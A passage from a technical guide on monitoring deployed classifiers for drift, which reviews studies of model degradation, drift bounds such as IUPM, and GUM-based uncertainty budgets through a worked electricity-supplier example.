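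The supplier can tell the two explanations apart by running the old and new versions of the software on the same cases. If they disagree, the recording process has changed. The supplier can also apply a known voltage to a meter at intervals, which serves the same purpose as re-scoring an anchor. The remedy depends on whether the new values still contain the old information. If the new software only reports volts in different units, the supplier can convert them back and the classifier will work as before. If the software adds random false reports, no conversion can recover the true voltage from the report alone. Retraining could then teach the classifier to rely less on the meter, but it could not restore the original accuracy unless other inputs supply the missing information.

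## How the effect of shift accumulates

Over a long deployment, many small shifts can add up to a large change in risk, or they can partly cancel. An old baseline or set of labels stays useful for longer when the shifts partly cancel.

### Measured degradation

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets, each covering several years, to measure how models age. They predicted flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. On each dataset they tested penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

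They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one they picked a random start date, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the start

A value of 2 means the error has doubled. The study reports degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although every model was reasonably accurate at the start and no dataset contained an abrupt change in the quantity to be predicted.

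The errors changed in several ways:

- In some combinations the error grew gradually, at most in proportion to the model's age.
- Other models failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to deteriorate.
- Sometimes the median error stayed low while the spread between simulated deployments widened. A typical model was still accurate, but an unlucky one was not.
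- Some errors rose and fell with the seasons, even when the model predicted delays less than an hour ahead. Training on three months of weather data instead of a full year made this cycle stronger.

Vela and colleagues give no threshold for counting a combination as degraded, so the 91% may include many slight declines. The simulated deployments also reuse the same few years of data, so they amount to far fewer than 20,000 independent pieces of evidence. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathology departments, warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many clinical tools will degrade.

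Vela and colleagues found that one model can fail on a dataset where another stays accurate, which shows that models differ in how sensitive they are to the same shift. This doesn't support their conclusion that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data, because the risk of an unchanged model can't change without a distribution shift.

### Clinical models followed for years

Simulated deployments leave out changes in how people use a model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The models, their inputs and their decision thresholds stayed the same throughout.

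The table shows each system's AUROC and calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
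| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis of outpatients | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcomes within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

The decline was gradual. In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC had hardly changed. A monitor that tracked only the AUROC would have missed this. The scan system, by contrast, had the smallest fall in calibration slope and the largest fall in AUROC.

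The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. Kopanitsa does not treat this association as proof of a cause, but it suggests that much of the accumulated shift can come from how staff record data rather than from the patients.

Other clinical studies found different rates and shapes of decline. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a suicide-risk model trained on pooled data lost an average of 5.1% of its AUROC over two years and 12.1% over eight, so the average yearly loss was smaller after the second year. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. The model trained on data from 2013 had the highest AUROC, at 0.881. The AUROC was 0.878 with data from 2017 and 0.852 with data from 2008, a difference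 of less than three points for training data nine years older.

Change can also come in episodes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use without updates from 2018 to 2023. Performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. Over the six simulated years, the average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the training data, but the average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The 0.04 understates the error to expect on new data because it comes from the data the model was fitted to. Even so, the model could still rank patients well while its predicted totals were wrong.

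Regular updates don't always restore a model's performance. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of outcomes after surgery from 2014 to 2023, and the accuracy and calibration of all three worsened. A monitoring procedure triggered two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Only the readmission model recovered both its accuracy and its calibration. Recalibration stabilised the calibration of the other two but did not restore their accuracy.

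*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found few studies that tracked a model for more than 12 months. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) also note that few practical reports on monitoring exist. Their team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has deployed 17 radiology algorithms since 2019.

### Carrying old labels forward

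If each period's change is small, an operator may be able to put an upper bound on the total change by adding up the changes. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) derive such a bound in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* for IUPM, a method that estimates the risk without new labels. IUPM relies on optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. The average distance under the best match is the Wasserstein distance between the sets.

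For the electricity supplier, the method would work as follows:

1. Match this week's messages to last week's by optimal transport.
2. Combine this match with all the earlier ones, so that each new message leads back to one or more labeled test messages.
3. Give the new message the labels of those test messages. If they disagree, the label becomes a probability.
4. Calculate the classifier's average loss with these labels.

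To see why the small steps matter, suppose two features place every message on a clock face. Urgent messages start in a cluster at 12 o'clock and routine ones in a cluster at 6, and both clusters move one hour clockwise each week. After six weeks they have swapped places, so a direct match with the test set would pair urgent messages with routine ones and mislabel them all. The weekly matches label every message correctly because they follow each cluster as it moves.

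The error limit depends on two numbers for each period i:

- εᵢ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the inputs in period i − 1 and those in period i.
- Lᵢ limits how quickly correct answers can change with distance. If a message from period i − 1 and one from period i are a distance d apart, their probabilities of being urgent differ by at most Lᵢ × d.

If both limits hold, then after t periods

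|true risk − estimated risk| ≤ L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + Lₜεₜ

(Koebler and colleagues print t instead of i inside the sum, but their definition gives each period its own constants.)

The proof follows one message back through its chain of matches. At each link, the probability that the message is urgent can change by at most Lᵢ times the length of the link. By the triangle inequality, the total change along the chain is at most the sum of the changes at its links. Averaged over all messages, the length of link i is the Wasserstein distance, which is at most εᵢ, so the average total change is at most the sum of the products Lᵢεᵢ. The last step assumes that the loss changes by no more than the label does, so the error in the estimated risk is also at most this sum.

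Suppose message length is the classifier's only input. If the Wasserstein distance between successive weeks' length distributions is 2 words, and the probability that a message is urgent changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per word of length, each week adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points to the limit.

The condition on Lᵢ requires a message that arrives in two successive weeks to have the same probability of being urgent both times, because identical messages are a distance of 0 apart. The regulator's new rule breaks this condition. The clock face satisfies it because no spot holds urgent messages one week and routine ones the next.

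### Tests of IUPM and its labelling step

Koebler and colleagues first tested IUPM on points in a plane. They rotated two clusters or two half-moons by 2 degrees at each of 100 steps, or moved one of two circles sideways. They then used handwritten digits rotated by 180 degrees over 20 steps, and photographs with seven kinds of gradually increasing distortion. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

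| Test | Best confidence-based method | Direct match to old labels | IUPM | IUPM with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating clusters | 43–45 | 42–47 | 29–30 | 3 |
| Rotating half-moons | 32–35 | 23–25 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Moving circle | 28–33 | 7–8 | 4 | 1 |
| Rotating digits | 48 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Distorted photographs | 7 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Matching in small steps clearly beat direct matching, but an estimate 29 points off is too inaccurate for monitoring. IUPM's advantage over the best confidence-based method was small on the photographs, the most realistic of these tests. The rotations also suit the method because the images change smoothly and keep their labels.

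In a test on real data, Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify the sitters' gender in US high-school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934, then estimated its accuracy for each year from 1936 to 2013. The accuracy hardly changed until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest it dropped because men's hairstyles around 1980 had come to resemble women's from around 1930. Only IUPM's estimate showed the drop, and it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

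New labels stop the error from accumulating. IUPM calculates an uncertainty for each case from the disagreement among its inherited labels. When the average uncertainty exceeds 0.1, the operator labels the most uncertain half of the current batch, and these labels replace the inherited ones. In the tests with points in a plane, this happened 10 to 15 times in 100 steps, so the operator labeled 5% to 7.5% of all cases. Choosing half the batch at random gave similar errors but triggered 22 to 35 rounds of labeling.

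Labels for a whole batch would reset the sum of Lᵢεᵢ to zero, while labels for half of it would reset the sum only for those cases and leave the rest with their inherited error. Like other label-free methods, the trigger can miss a new rule from the regulator, because the inherited labels may all agree and all be wrong. An operator therefore also needs some labels on a fixed schedule, and the best timing depends on the label budget.

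### Directed and random drift

The sum of Lᵢεᵢ is a worst case, in which every week's change pushes the error in the same direction. The risk itself can accumulate this way. If an operator accepts a rise of 5 points and the risk rises by 0.4 points every week, it reaches that limit in 5/0.4 = 12.5 weeks.

Now suppose the risk rises or falls by 0.4 points each week with equal probability, independently of earlier weeks. The average change is zero and the weekly variances add, so the standard deviation of the total change after n weeks is 0.4 × √n points. It reaches 5 points after (5/0.4)² ≈ 156 weeks. For the supplier's tolerance of 2 points, it takes 25 weeks, compared with 5 weeks if the risk changes by 0.4 points in the same direction every week.

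| Weeks | Rise if every step is upward | Standard deviation if steps are random | Chance that random steps have ever raised the risk by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.2 points | 1.4 points | 0.01% |
| 52 | 20.8 points | 2.9 points | 7% |
| 156 | 62.4 points | 5.0 points | 30% |

If no week can add more than 0.4 points, the rise can't exceed 5 points within 12.5 weeks, whatever the pattern of changes. The 156-week figure is based only on the typical size of random drift. If an operator waited that long to measure again, the rise would have about a 30% chance of exceeding the tolerance at some point during the wait, even if the drift were random.

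A small trend makes the figure for random drift misleading. Suppose the risk rises by an average of 0.1 points a week, with random weekly variation of 0.4 points. After 16 weeks the trend has added 1.6 points, which equals the standard deviation of the accumulated random variation. The trend takes 64 weeks to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for telling a trend from chance. By then it has added 6.4 points, which exceeds the 5-point tolerance, so an operator can't safely assume that drift is random just because a short record shows no trend.

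The guarantee has the opposite weakness of overstating the change in risk when shifts reverse. If the risk rises in winter and falls in summer, the sum keeps growing even though the risk returns to its old level every year. At 0.4 percentage points a week, the sum reaches 100 points after 250 weeks, and the guarantee no longer rules out any error rate.

### How fast the inputs move and how strongly the model responds

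In Vela and colleagues' data, the same shift damaged some models and not others. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) gives a bound that accounts for this difference. The Jacobian, J, lists how quickly a model's score changes as each input changes. If the inputs Xₜ move with velocity Ẋₜ, the score changes at the rate JẊₜ. Fast movement therefore does little harm if it is in a direction to which the model hardly responds.

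Over a deployment of length T, Landers proves that

variance of the risk over time ≤ (β²T/π²) × ∫₀ᵀ E‖JẊₜ‖² dt

The constant β limits how quickly the risk can change relative to the score. The proof has two steps. First, a risk that changes slowly can't vary much within a fixed period. Second, if β is a valid limit, the risk can change quickly only if the scores do.

This variance describes how much the risk fluctuates during deployment, not how far it has risen above the baseline. A classifier whose error rate jumps from 8% to 13% on the first day and stays there has a variance of zero. If its error rate climbs steadily by 5 points over the period, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points. Under the same assumptions, the rise is at most β times the average total distance that the scores move. This limit accumulates over time in the same way as IUPM's sum.

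The bound can fail even under pure covariate shift. Suppose the supplier's classifier ignores message length, but short messages are less often urgent. When messages become shorter, its scores stay the same, but its error rate changes because fewer messages are urgent. Landers simulated similar models, whose scores barely responded to the changing input. In all 400 runs where the probability of each answer depended on the input, the variance exceeded the bound. A version of the bound with an extra term for the change in correct answers held in every run.

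In a study of real sensor drift, Landers trained networks to identify five gases from the readings of 16 ageing sensors. The data came in ten batches over three years. Landers used the first five batches for training and tuning, and the last five to simulate deployment. Some networks were trained with a penalty for responding strongly to changes in the inputs, either in all directions or mainly in the four directions in which the sensors had already drifted.

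| Training | Accuracy in deployment | Average loss | Variance of loss across batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58% | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Penalty only along past drift | 68% | 1.24 | 0.34 |
| Strong penalty along past drift, weak penalty elsewhere | 66% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Equal penalty in all directions | 50% | 1.27 | 0.02 |

The network with the steadiest loss was also the least accurate, so low variance alone is a poor goal. Past drift was still informative, since a penalty along the four directions of past drift worked better than one along any of ten random sets of four directions.

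Landers also proposes a monitoring score that needs no labels. It multiplies the squared speed of the average input by the model's squared sensitivity in the direction of movement. On air quality and electricity use data, the score, averaged over two or three periods, had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the squared change in risk in the next period. This correlation is weak, and a squared change doesn't show whether risk rose or fell.

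### More data does not remove drift

Averaging over a longer period reduces sampling noise, but under steady drift it doesn't make the average a better guide to the next period. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, studies the prequential gap, the difference between the average loss observed so far and the average risk the same predictions would have had one step later. Leaving out a small remainder that arises when the model's own decisions affect the data, the expected gap after T steps is at most

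√(2π) × σ/√T + Lₚ × C_T/T

Here σ measures the noise in a single loss, C_T bounds the total movement of the data distribution, and Lₚ bounds the change in risk per unit of movement. Zaichyk measures movement by the Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when two distributions are easier to tell apart from data.

The sampling part shrinks as T grows. Under steady drift, C_T grows in proportion to T, so the drift part stays the same. A simulation with normally distributed data showed both effects. Zaichyk also proves that no better rate is possible in general, because some drifting processes produce a gap of this order.

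With 200 labels a week, the supplier's average error rate over T weeks has a sampling error of about 1.9/√T points. After 23 weeks this falls to 0.4 points, the same as the weekly drift in the earlier example. After that, drift is the larger source of error, and adding more weeks of data helps little.

The prequential gap compares each step with the next one, not with the baseline. If the risk rises by 0.4 points a week, the drift part of the gap stays at 0.4 points, while after a year the risk is 20.8 points above the baseline. A monitor that compares each week only with the week before, or keeps moving its threshold to match recent data, would therefore miss any rise that is slow enough.

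### Which constants an operator can estimate

An operator can use these results as guarantees only if the constants in them are known.

| Result | What it limits | Effect of steady drift | What unlabeled data can provide | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IUPM | Error of the estimated risk | Limit grows in proportion to time | An estimate of εᵢ | Lᵢ |
| Landers | Variance of the risk during deployment | Limit on the standard deviation grows in proportion to time | Speed of the inputs and the model's sensitivity | How correct answers change with the inputs |
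| Zaichyk | Gap between past losses and next-step risk | Drift part stays the same | A lower limit on movement | The full movement, C_T |

Estimating εᵢ needs only inputs, but sampling noise makes the estimate too high. Suppose message lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 words. Two weekly samples of 200 messages would be about 2.6 words apart on average, even if the distribution had not changed. With 3,000 messages a week, this error would still be about 0.7 words, and it would be added to IUPM's sum every week.

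Estimating Lᵢ requires labels from two successive periods. Koebler and colleagues find the closest pair of cases, one from each period, that have different labels, and divide 1 by the distance between them. This gives only a lower bound on Lᵢ, because a larger sample might contain a closer pair. On the yearbook portraits, the sum calculated from these estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. The sum can indicate when to distrust an estimate, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error. An operator with labels for every period could also measure the risk directly.

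Some constants are known in advance but give very loose limits. For a loss of 0 or 1, Zaichyk's results imply that Lₚ is at most 0.5. When the storm doubles the share of urgent messages from 20% to 40%, the Fisher–Rao distance is about 0.44, so the risk could change by up to 22 percentage points, but it rises by only 3.

The full movement C_T is harder to obtain. Zaichyk proves that any fixed summary of the data, such as a histogram of scores, can show at most as much movement as the data themselves. Movement in the summary beyond sampling noise is therefore evidence of drift, but a small movement doesn't show that the data are stable. In an experiment with sales records, movement in the model's predictions alone had a rank correlation of 0.27 with changes in risk from one step to the next, compared with 0.62 to 0.64 for summaries that also included features such as order quantity.

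An operator with several years of labeled history can avoid most of these constants by running Vela and colleagues' test on it. The supplier could train its classifier on one year of old messages, measure the error rate on progressively later messages, and repeat this from many start dates. If the error rate rose by more than 2 points within 20 weeks in a tenth of these trials, the supplier could schedule a fresh measurement before week 20. The trials measure how often past drift exceeded the tolerance, so they estimate typical drift but don't guarantee a limit on future drift. Five years of records would cover only five winters, and they can't show the effect of an event such as the regulator's new rule if nothing similar happened in that time.

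## Combining the sources of error in one budget

Drift, sampling noise, grader errors and an inaccurate baseline all distort the same reported figure, so an operator needs a single estimate of how far off that figure may be. People who calibrate instruments have had a standard procedure for this since the 1990s, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). The corrected edition is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

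### Applying the GUM to classifiers

The GUM deals with quantities, such as lengths and voltages, but a classifier's output is a category, such as "urgent", and categories have no average or standard deviation. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the GUM by giving each output a probability for every class, for example 80% urgent and 20% routine. It lists five sources of uncertainty in a single prediction: errors in the training data, inputs that don't settle which class is right, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and errors in the new inputs.

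A monitor reports an error rate, which is a quantity, so the GUM applies to it without extension. The five sources don't belong in the monitor's budget as separate lines, because they cause the classifier's mistakes, which the error rate already counts. The extension becomes useful when a monitor has no labels and averages class probabilities instead, as confidence-based estimation does, because errors in the probabilities then become errors in the reported rate.

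### Building the budget

Suppose the electricity supplier starts again with a new classifier. Experts label 750 test messages and find 60 mistakes, a baseline of 8%. Some months after the launch, a language model grades 500 randomly chosen messages, and the supplier wants to rely on the result for the next 25 weeks. The first six steps below follow the GUM closely, and the last two adapt it to long monitoring:

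1. Define the reported quantity.
2. List the sources of error.
3. Estimate the size of each one, from repeated measurements or from other knowledge.
4. Work out how strongly each source affects the reported figure.
5. Estimate which errors tend to occur together.
6. Combine them.
7. Set an alarm margin and an expiry date.
8. Compare the result with a fresh audit labeled by experts.

The supplier wants to know how far the risk has risen since the baseline, at any time in the next 25 weeks:

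rise in risk = (graded error rate − grader's bias) − baseline error rate + drift since the sample

This definition determines which sources of error matter. The formula includes drift only because the supplier will still be using the figure after the risk has changed. A report on the error rate in the week of the sample would not need a drift term.

An overall rate can also hide a failure on one kind of message. In a test by Li, a monitor that pooled all items never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one group, even when the strong grader scored 30% of the items, but a monitor that tracked each group separately detected it.

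For the third step, JCGM distinguishes Type A estimates, which come from the statistics of repeated observations, from Type B estimates, which come from anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or experience. The supplier's four estimates are:

- Baseline: with 750 messages and an error rate of 8%, the standard deviation is 1.0 points.
- Sampling: with 500 messages, it is 1.2 points.
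- Grader: earlier comparisons with experts suggest that the grader's remaining bias lies between −1.4 and +1.4 points, and the supplier has no reason to favour any value in that range. The GUM's formula for such a case is the half-width divided by √3, which gives 0.8 points.
- Drift: in past years the risk moved up or down at random by about 0.4 points a week. Over 25 weeks this gives 0.4 × √25 = 2.0 points.

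A Type A estimate is not always the better one. JCGM calculates that a standard deviation estimated from 10 observations is uncertain by about 24%, and one estimated from 50 observations by 10%. If the supplier had estimated its drift from ten past half-year changes, the estimate of 2.0 could easily have been 1.5 or 2.5.

A common mistake at this stage is to count an error twice. If the supplier estimated sampling noise from the scatter of past monthly figures, that estimate would already include some drift, and a separate drift term would count it again. Another mistake is to widen the budget to cover a known bias instead of correcting it. If the risk has been rising by 0.1 points a week, the supplier should add 2.5 points to its forecast for week 25 and budget only for the uncertainty in the trend.

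The fourth step needs sensitivity coefficients, which give the change in the reported figure per unit of error in each source. In the formula above they are all 1 or −1, so a 1-point error in the baseline shifts the reported rise by 1 point. The coefficients for the Rogan–Gladen correction are less obvious. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, at a true error rate of 2%, a 1-point error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by (1 − R)/J, or 1.13 points, and a 1-point error in sensitivity shifts it by R/J, or 0.02 points. If the calculation is too complicated for a formula, the operator can estimate each coefficient by changing one input slightly and seeing how far the result moves.

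### Three rules for combining errors

The simplest rule adds bounds. If the error from source i can never exceed aᵢ, then

|total error| ≤ |c₁|a₁ + |c₂|a₂ + … + |cₙ|aₙ

where cᵢ is the sensitivity coefficient. The errors may depend on one another in any way, because the sum already covers the case where they all reach their limits in the same direction. The limit on accumulated drift in IUPM is a sum of this kind.

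The GUM's own rule works with standard deviations. If source i has standard deviation uᵢ, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors from sources i and j, then the combined standard deviation u satisfies

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of sources and contains the covariances. If all correlations are zero, this sum is zero and the formula reduces to the root sum of squares. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) presents that shorter formula, for independent sources, as the "law of propagation of uncertainty". The GUM also uses that name for the version with covariances, so a reader who knows only the short formula may leave out the covariances. If all correlations are 1 and the coefficients have the same sign, the formula amounts to adding the standard deviations.

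The third rule, the union bound, combines probabilities. If limit i fails with probability at most δᵢ, then

P(at least one limit fails) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Adding the failure probabilities does not require the failures to be independent. When failures overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, so it can be higher than the probability of at least one failure but never lower. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this rule when they add δ_S and δ_T.

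| Rule | What the operator enters | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding bounds | A limit on each error | A limit on the total error | Every limit holds |
| Root sum of squares with covariances | Standard deviations and correlations | The standard deviation of the total | The correlations are right, and small errors have proportional effects |
| Union bound | The chance that each limit fails | A limit on the chance that any fails | Each chance is right |

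The inputs to these rules are different kinds of number, even when they look alike. A drift of "2.0 points" could be a limit that the drift never exceeds, or a standard deviation, which it exceeds about a third of the time. A failure probability, such as a 5% chance of a false alarm, has different units from a 5-point error because it measures how often something happens rather than how large it is.

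The operator therefore has to convert the limits to standard deviations, or the standard deviations to limits, before combining them. Converting a limit to a standard deviation requires an assumption about how likely the values within the limit are. Dividing by √3 assumes they are all equally likely, and dividing by √6 assumes values near the middle are more likely. JCGM warns that putting the largest conceivable error straight into the formula gives a result with no clear meaning. Converting a standard deviation to a limit requires assuming a distribution and accepting some chance that the error exceeds the limit. Every useful limit on sampling error carries that chance, because a random sample of 500 messages could in principle consist entirely of mistakes.

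### The supplier's budget

| Source | Standard deviation, in points | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Sampling | 1.2 | 1.44 | 20% |
| Grader | 0.8 | 0.64 | 9% |
| Drift | 2.0 | 4.00 | 56% |
| Plain addition | 5.0 | | |
| Root sum of squares, uncorrelated | 2.7 | 7.08 | |
| Root sum of squares, grader and drift errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.9 | 8.68 | |

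The correlation adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 to the sum of squares. If the two errors tended to cancel, with a correlation of −0.5, the 1.6 would be subtracted instead and the result would be 2.3 points.

The 5.0 points is a sum of four standard deviations, so it is the standard deviation the total error would have if the four errors were perfectly correlated. It would be a worst case only if the four figures were strict limits. The actual error can exceed 5.0 points, and does so about 6% of the time if the errors are uncorrelated and roughly normal.

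Drift accounts for more than half of the total, so a larger sample would help little. Eliminating sampling error entirely would reduce the total only from 2.7 to 2.4 points, assuming the errors are uncorrelated.

For an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time, the GUM multiplies the combined standard deviation by 2. That gives ±5.3 points without correlation and ±5.9 with it. The union bound holds however the errors depend on one another, but its interval is about twice as wide. If the supplier accepts the grader's limit of 1.4 points as strict, that limit uses none of the 5% failure probability. The other three sources get a third each, which sets their limits at 2.4 standard deviations. The total is 2.4 × (1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0) + 1.4, or about 11.5 points.

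### Averaging over a year

Now suppose the language model grades 500 messages every month, and the supplier reports the average rise in risk over the past year. This average covers the same months as the messages, so drift after the sample no longer adds error. If the monthly sampling errors are independent, the sampling error falls to 1.2/√12 = 0.35 points.

The grader's error stays at 0.8 points and the baseline error at 1.0, because each is the same in all twelve monthly figures and therefore in their average. The combined standard deviation falls only from 1.8 points for one month to 1.3 for the year, and no number of additional months could bring it below 1.28. An analyst who wrongly treated all three errors as independent from month to month would divide 1.8 by √12 and report 0.5 points.

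JCGM derives this for any instrument with a constant unknown offset. If the offset has standard deviation u(α) and single readings scatter with standard deviation s, the average of n readings has variance u(α)² + s²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows. In another example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms.

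The baseline error was random when the supplier drew its 750 test messages, but it acts as a constant bias in every later comparison with that fixed baseline. For this reason, the GUM avoids sorting errors permanently into "random" and "systematic".

If the supplier used the year's average as a forecast, the budget would have to include drift error again. That error would be larger than for a single fresh sample, because the year's messages are already about six months old on average.

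### Causes of correlation

One change in the inputs can affect both the classifier and the grader. Suppose messages with photographs are becoming more common. The grader overlooks many mistakes on these messages, so the graded error rate is too low. The share of these messages keeps growing after the sample, which raises the risk further above the reported figure. Both errors make the reported figure too low, so they add up. If the grader were too strict on photographs, its error would instead offset part of the drift.

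A shared calibration set can also cause two errors that both exaggerate the rise in risk. If the supplier used the same 750 messages to measure the baseline and the grader's false-flag rate, and too few of them were difficult, both estimates would be too low. With the false-flag rate underestimated, the correction would remove too few flags and leave the current error rate too high. The rise would then be measured from a baseline that is too low to a current rate that is too high.

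The classifier and the grader may also come from the same provider or have been trained on the same data. Du (2025), in *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models*, notes that models trained on the same data can have dependent errors, while existing methods often assume independence. Du offers a way to calculate the joint distribution of several models' outputs, but the work is theoretical and contains no measured correlations. The risk for the supplier is that the grader misses the classifier's new mistakes, in which case the grader's measured sensitivity would be too high for those mistakes.

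The operator can estimate a correlation from past pairs of errors, but the estimate is imprecise when there are only a few pairs. If 12 pairs gave a correlation of 0.5, a 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8. This imprecision has a limited effect on the supplier's budget, where the combined figure would only range from 2.6 to 3.1 points across that interval.

JCGM also describes avoiding the correlation by listing the common cause as a separate source of error. Suppose uncertainty about the share of photographs contributes 1.6 points to the drift error and 0.5 points to the grader's error, always in the same direction. Those contributions add up to 2.1 points, and the remaining parts of the two errors are independent of each other.

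| Source | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Share of messages with photographs | 2.1 |
| Other drift | 1.2 |
| Other grader error | 0.6 |
| Baseline | 1.0 |
| Sampling | 1.2 |
| Root sum of squares | 2.9 |

The total is the same as before, but this version shows the supplier what to work on. Counting the photographs each week requires no labels and would reduce the largest item in the budget.

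### Too cautious or too hopeful

Engineers once deliberately overstated uncertainties to be safe. JCGM rejects this, arguing that nobody can normally say whether a larger or smaller uncertainty is safer. Understating it makes people trust a figure too much, and overstating it can lead them to buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products. The argument is even stronger for a monitor. If the supplier doubled the 5.0 points from plain addition and used that as its margin against false alarms, a rise in the error rate from 8% to 18% would not set off the alarm.

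Plain addition is still right when the error bounds are strict limits that the errors could all reach at once. A steady trend in the inputs can push every week's drift in the same direction, and root-sum-of-squares would then understate the total error.

The objection to adding errors as squares is that the operator may not know how they are correlated. The GUM allows a covariance to be treated as zero when there is too little information to estimate it, but an unknown correlation may be large. The operator can test how much the correlation matters by setting it to 1. For the supplier's grader and drift errors, this raises the combined error from 2.7 points to 3.2, so the choice can't change the result much.

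A wrong drift estimate can do more harm. The 2.0 points come from past years, and if those years were calm, the figure is too low. Drift also dominates the budget, so the 95% interval calculated from the standard deviation depends heavily on the shape of the drift distribution. People usually justify assuming a normal distribution on the grounds that many errors of similar size add up, which isn't the case here. JCGM's 2008 supplement on Monte Carlo methods avoids the assumption by propagating whole distributions, but the operator still has to supply a realistic one for drift.

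Leaving a source of error out of the budget is a greater danger still, and a more cautious rule for combining the sources can't make up for it. In the earlier example, the regulator's new rule raised the risk by 12 points, and no line in the supplier's budget covers it. That rise exceeds the 5.0 points given by plain addition as well as the smaller total of 2.7.

Root-sum-of-squares with covariances is therefore the better rule for a regular report, and pairs of errors whose correlation is in doubt can be checked by setting it to 1. An alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms needs the union bound. A budget can also add a fixed limit on drift to a statistical margin. Without drift, the supplier's combined standard deviation is 1.8 points, so the error at the time of the sample is within about 3.5 points 95% of the time. If the risk can't move by more than 0.4 points a week, the supplier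 can add 2.0 points to cover the next five weeks and quote a margin of 5.5 points at the same 95% level.

### The alarm margin

The GUM does not cover how to act on an uncertain measurement, but a companion guide (JCGM, 2012) covers how to decide whether an item meets a specification. If the supplier raised an alarm whenever the reported rise exceeded its 2-point tolerance, the decision could be wrong up to half the time when the true rise was close to 2 points. A guard band, which is a gap between the tolerance and the alarm threshold, reduces either false alarms or missed rises but increases the other.

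Traffic police use a guard band to avoid false accusations. In one of JCGM's examples, a radar has a standard deviation of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads at least 107 km/h. Manufacturers who must prove that a part meets specification place the band on the other side of the limit and accept only parts that measure well inside it. With a band of two standard deviations, the chance of accepting a bad part is at most 2.3%.

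The supplier's combined standard deviation of 2.9 points gives a band of 5.9 points on either side of the tolerance:

| Corrected error rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 4.1% | The rise is very probably within the tolerance |
| 4.1% to 15.9% | The measurement can't settle it |
| Above 15.9% | The rise very probably exceeds the tolerance |

A budget like this shows that the measurement is too imprecise for the tolerance. For comparison, JCGM cites a rule for checking measuring instruments that limits twice the standard deviation to a third of the permitted error. For a 2-point tolerance, the standard deviation could be at most 0.33 points, about a ninth of the supplier's. Even if every other error were zero, the baseline would need about 6,600 test messages to meet this limit. The supplier has to measure more precisely or accept either a wider tolerance or more wrong decisions.

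These percentages apply to a single check. A monitor that checks continuously needs a confidence sequence for the sampling error, and a union bound can then account for the grader's error. If the grader's average bias never exceeds 1.4 points, raising Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm line from U + ε to U + ε + 1.4 preserves the false-alarm limit of δ_S + δ_T. If the 1.4 could be wrong with probability δ_G, the limit becomes δ_S + δ_T + δ_G. The higher line also lets another 1.4 points of real deterioration go undetected.

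### The expiry date

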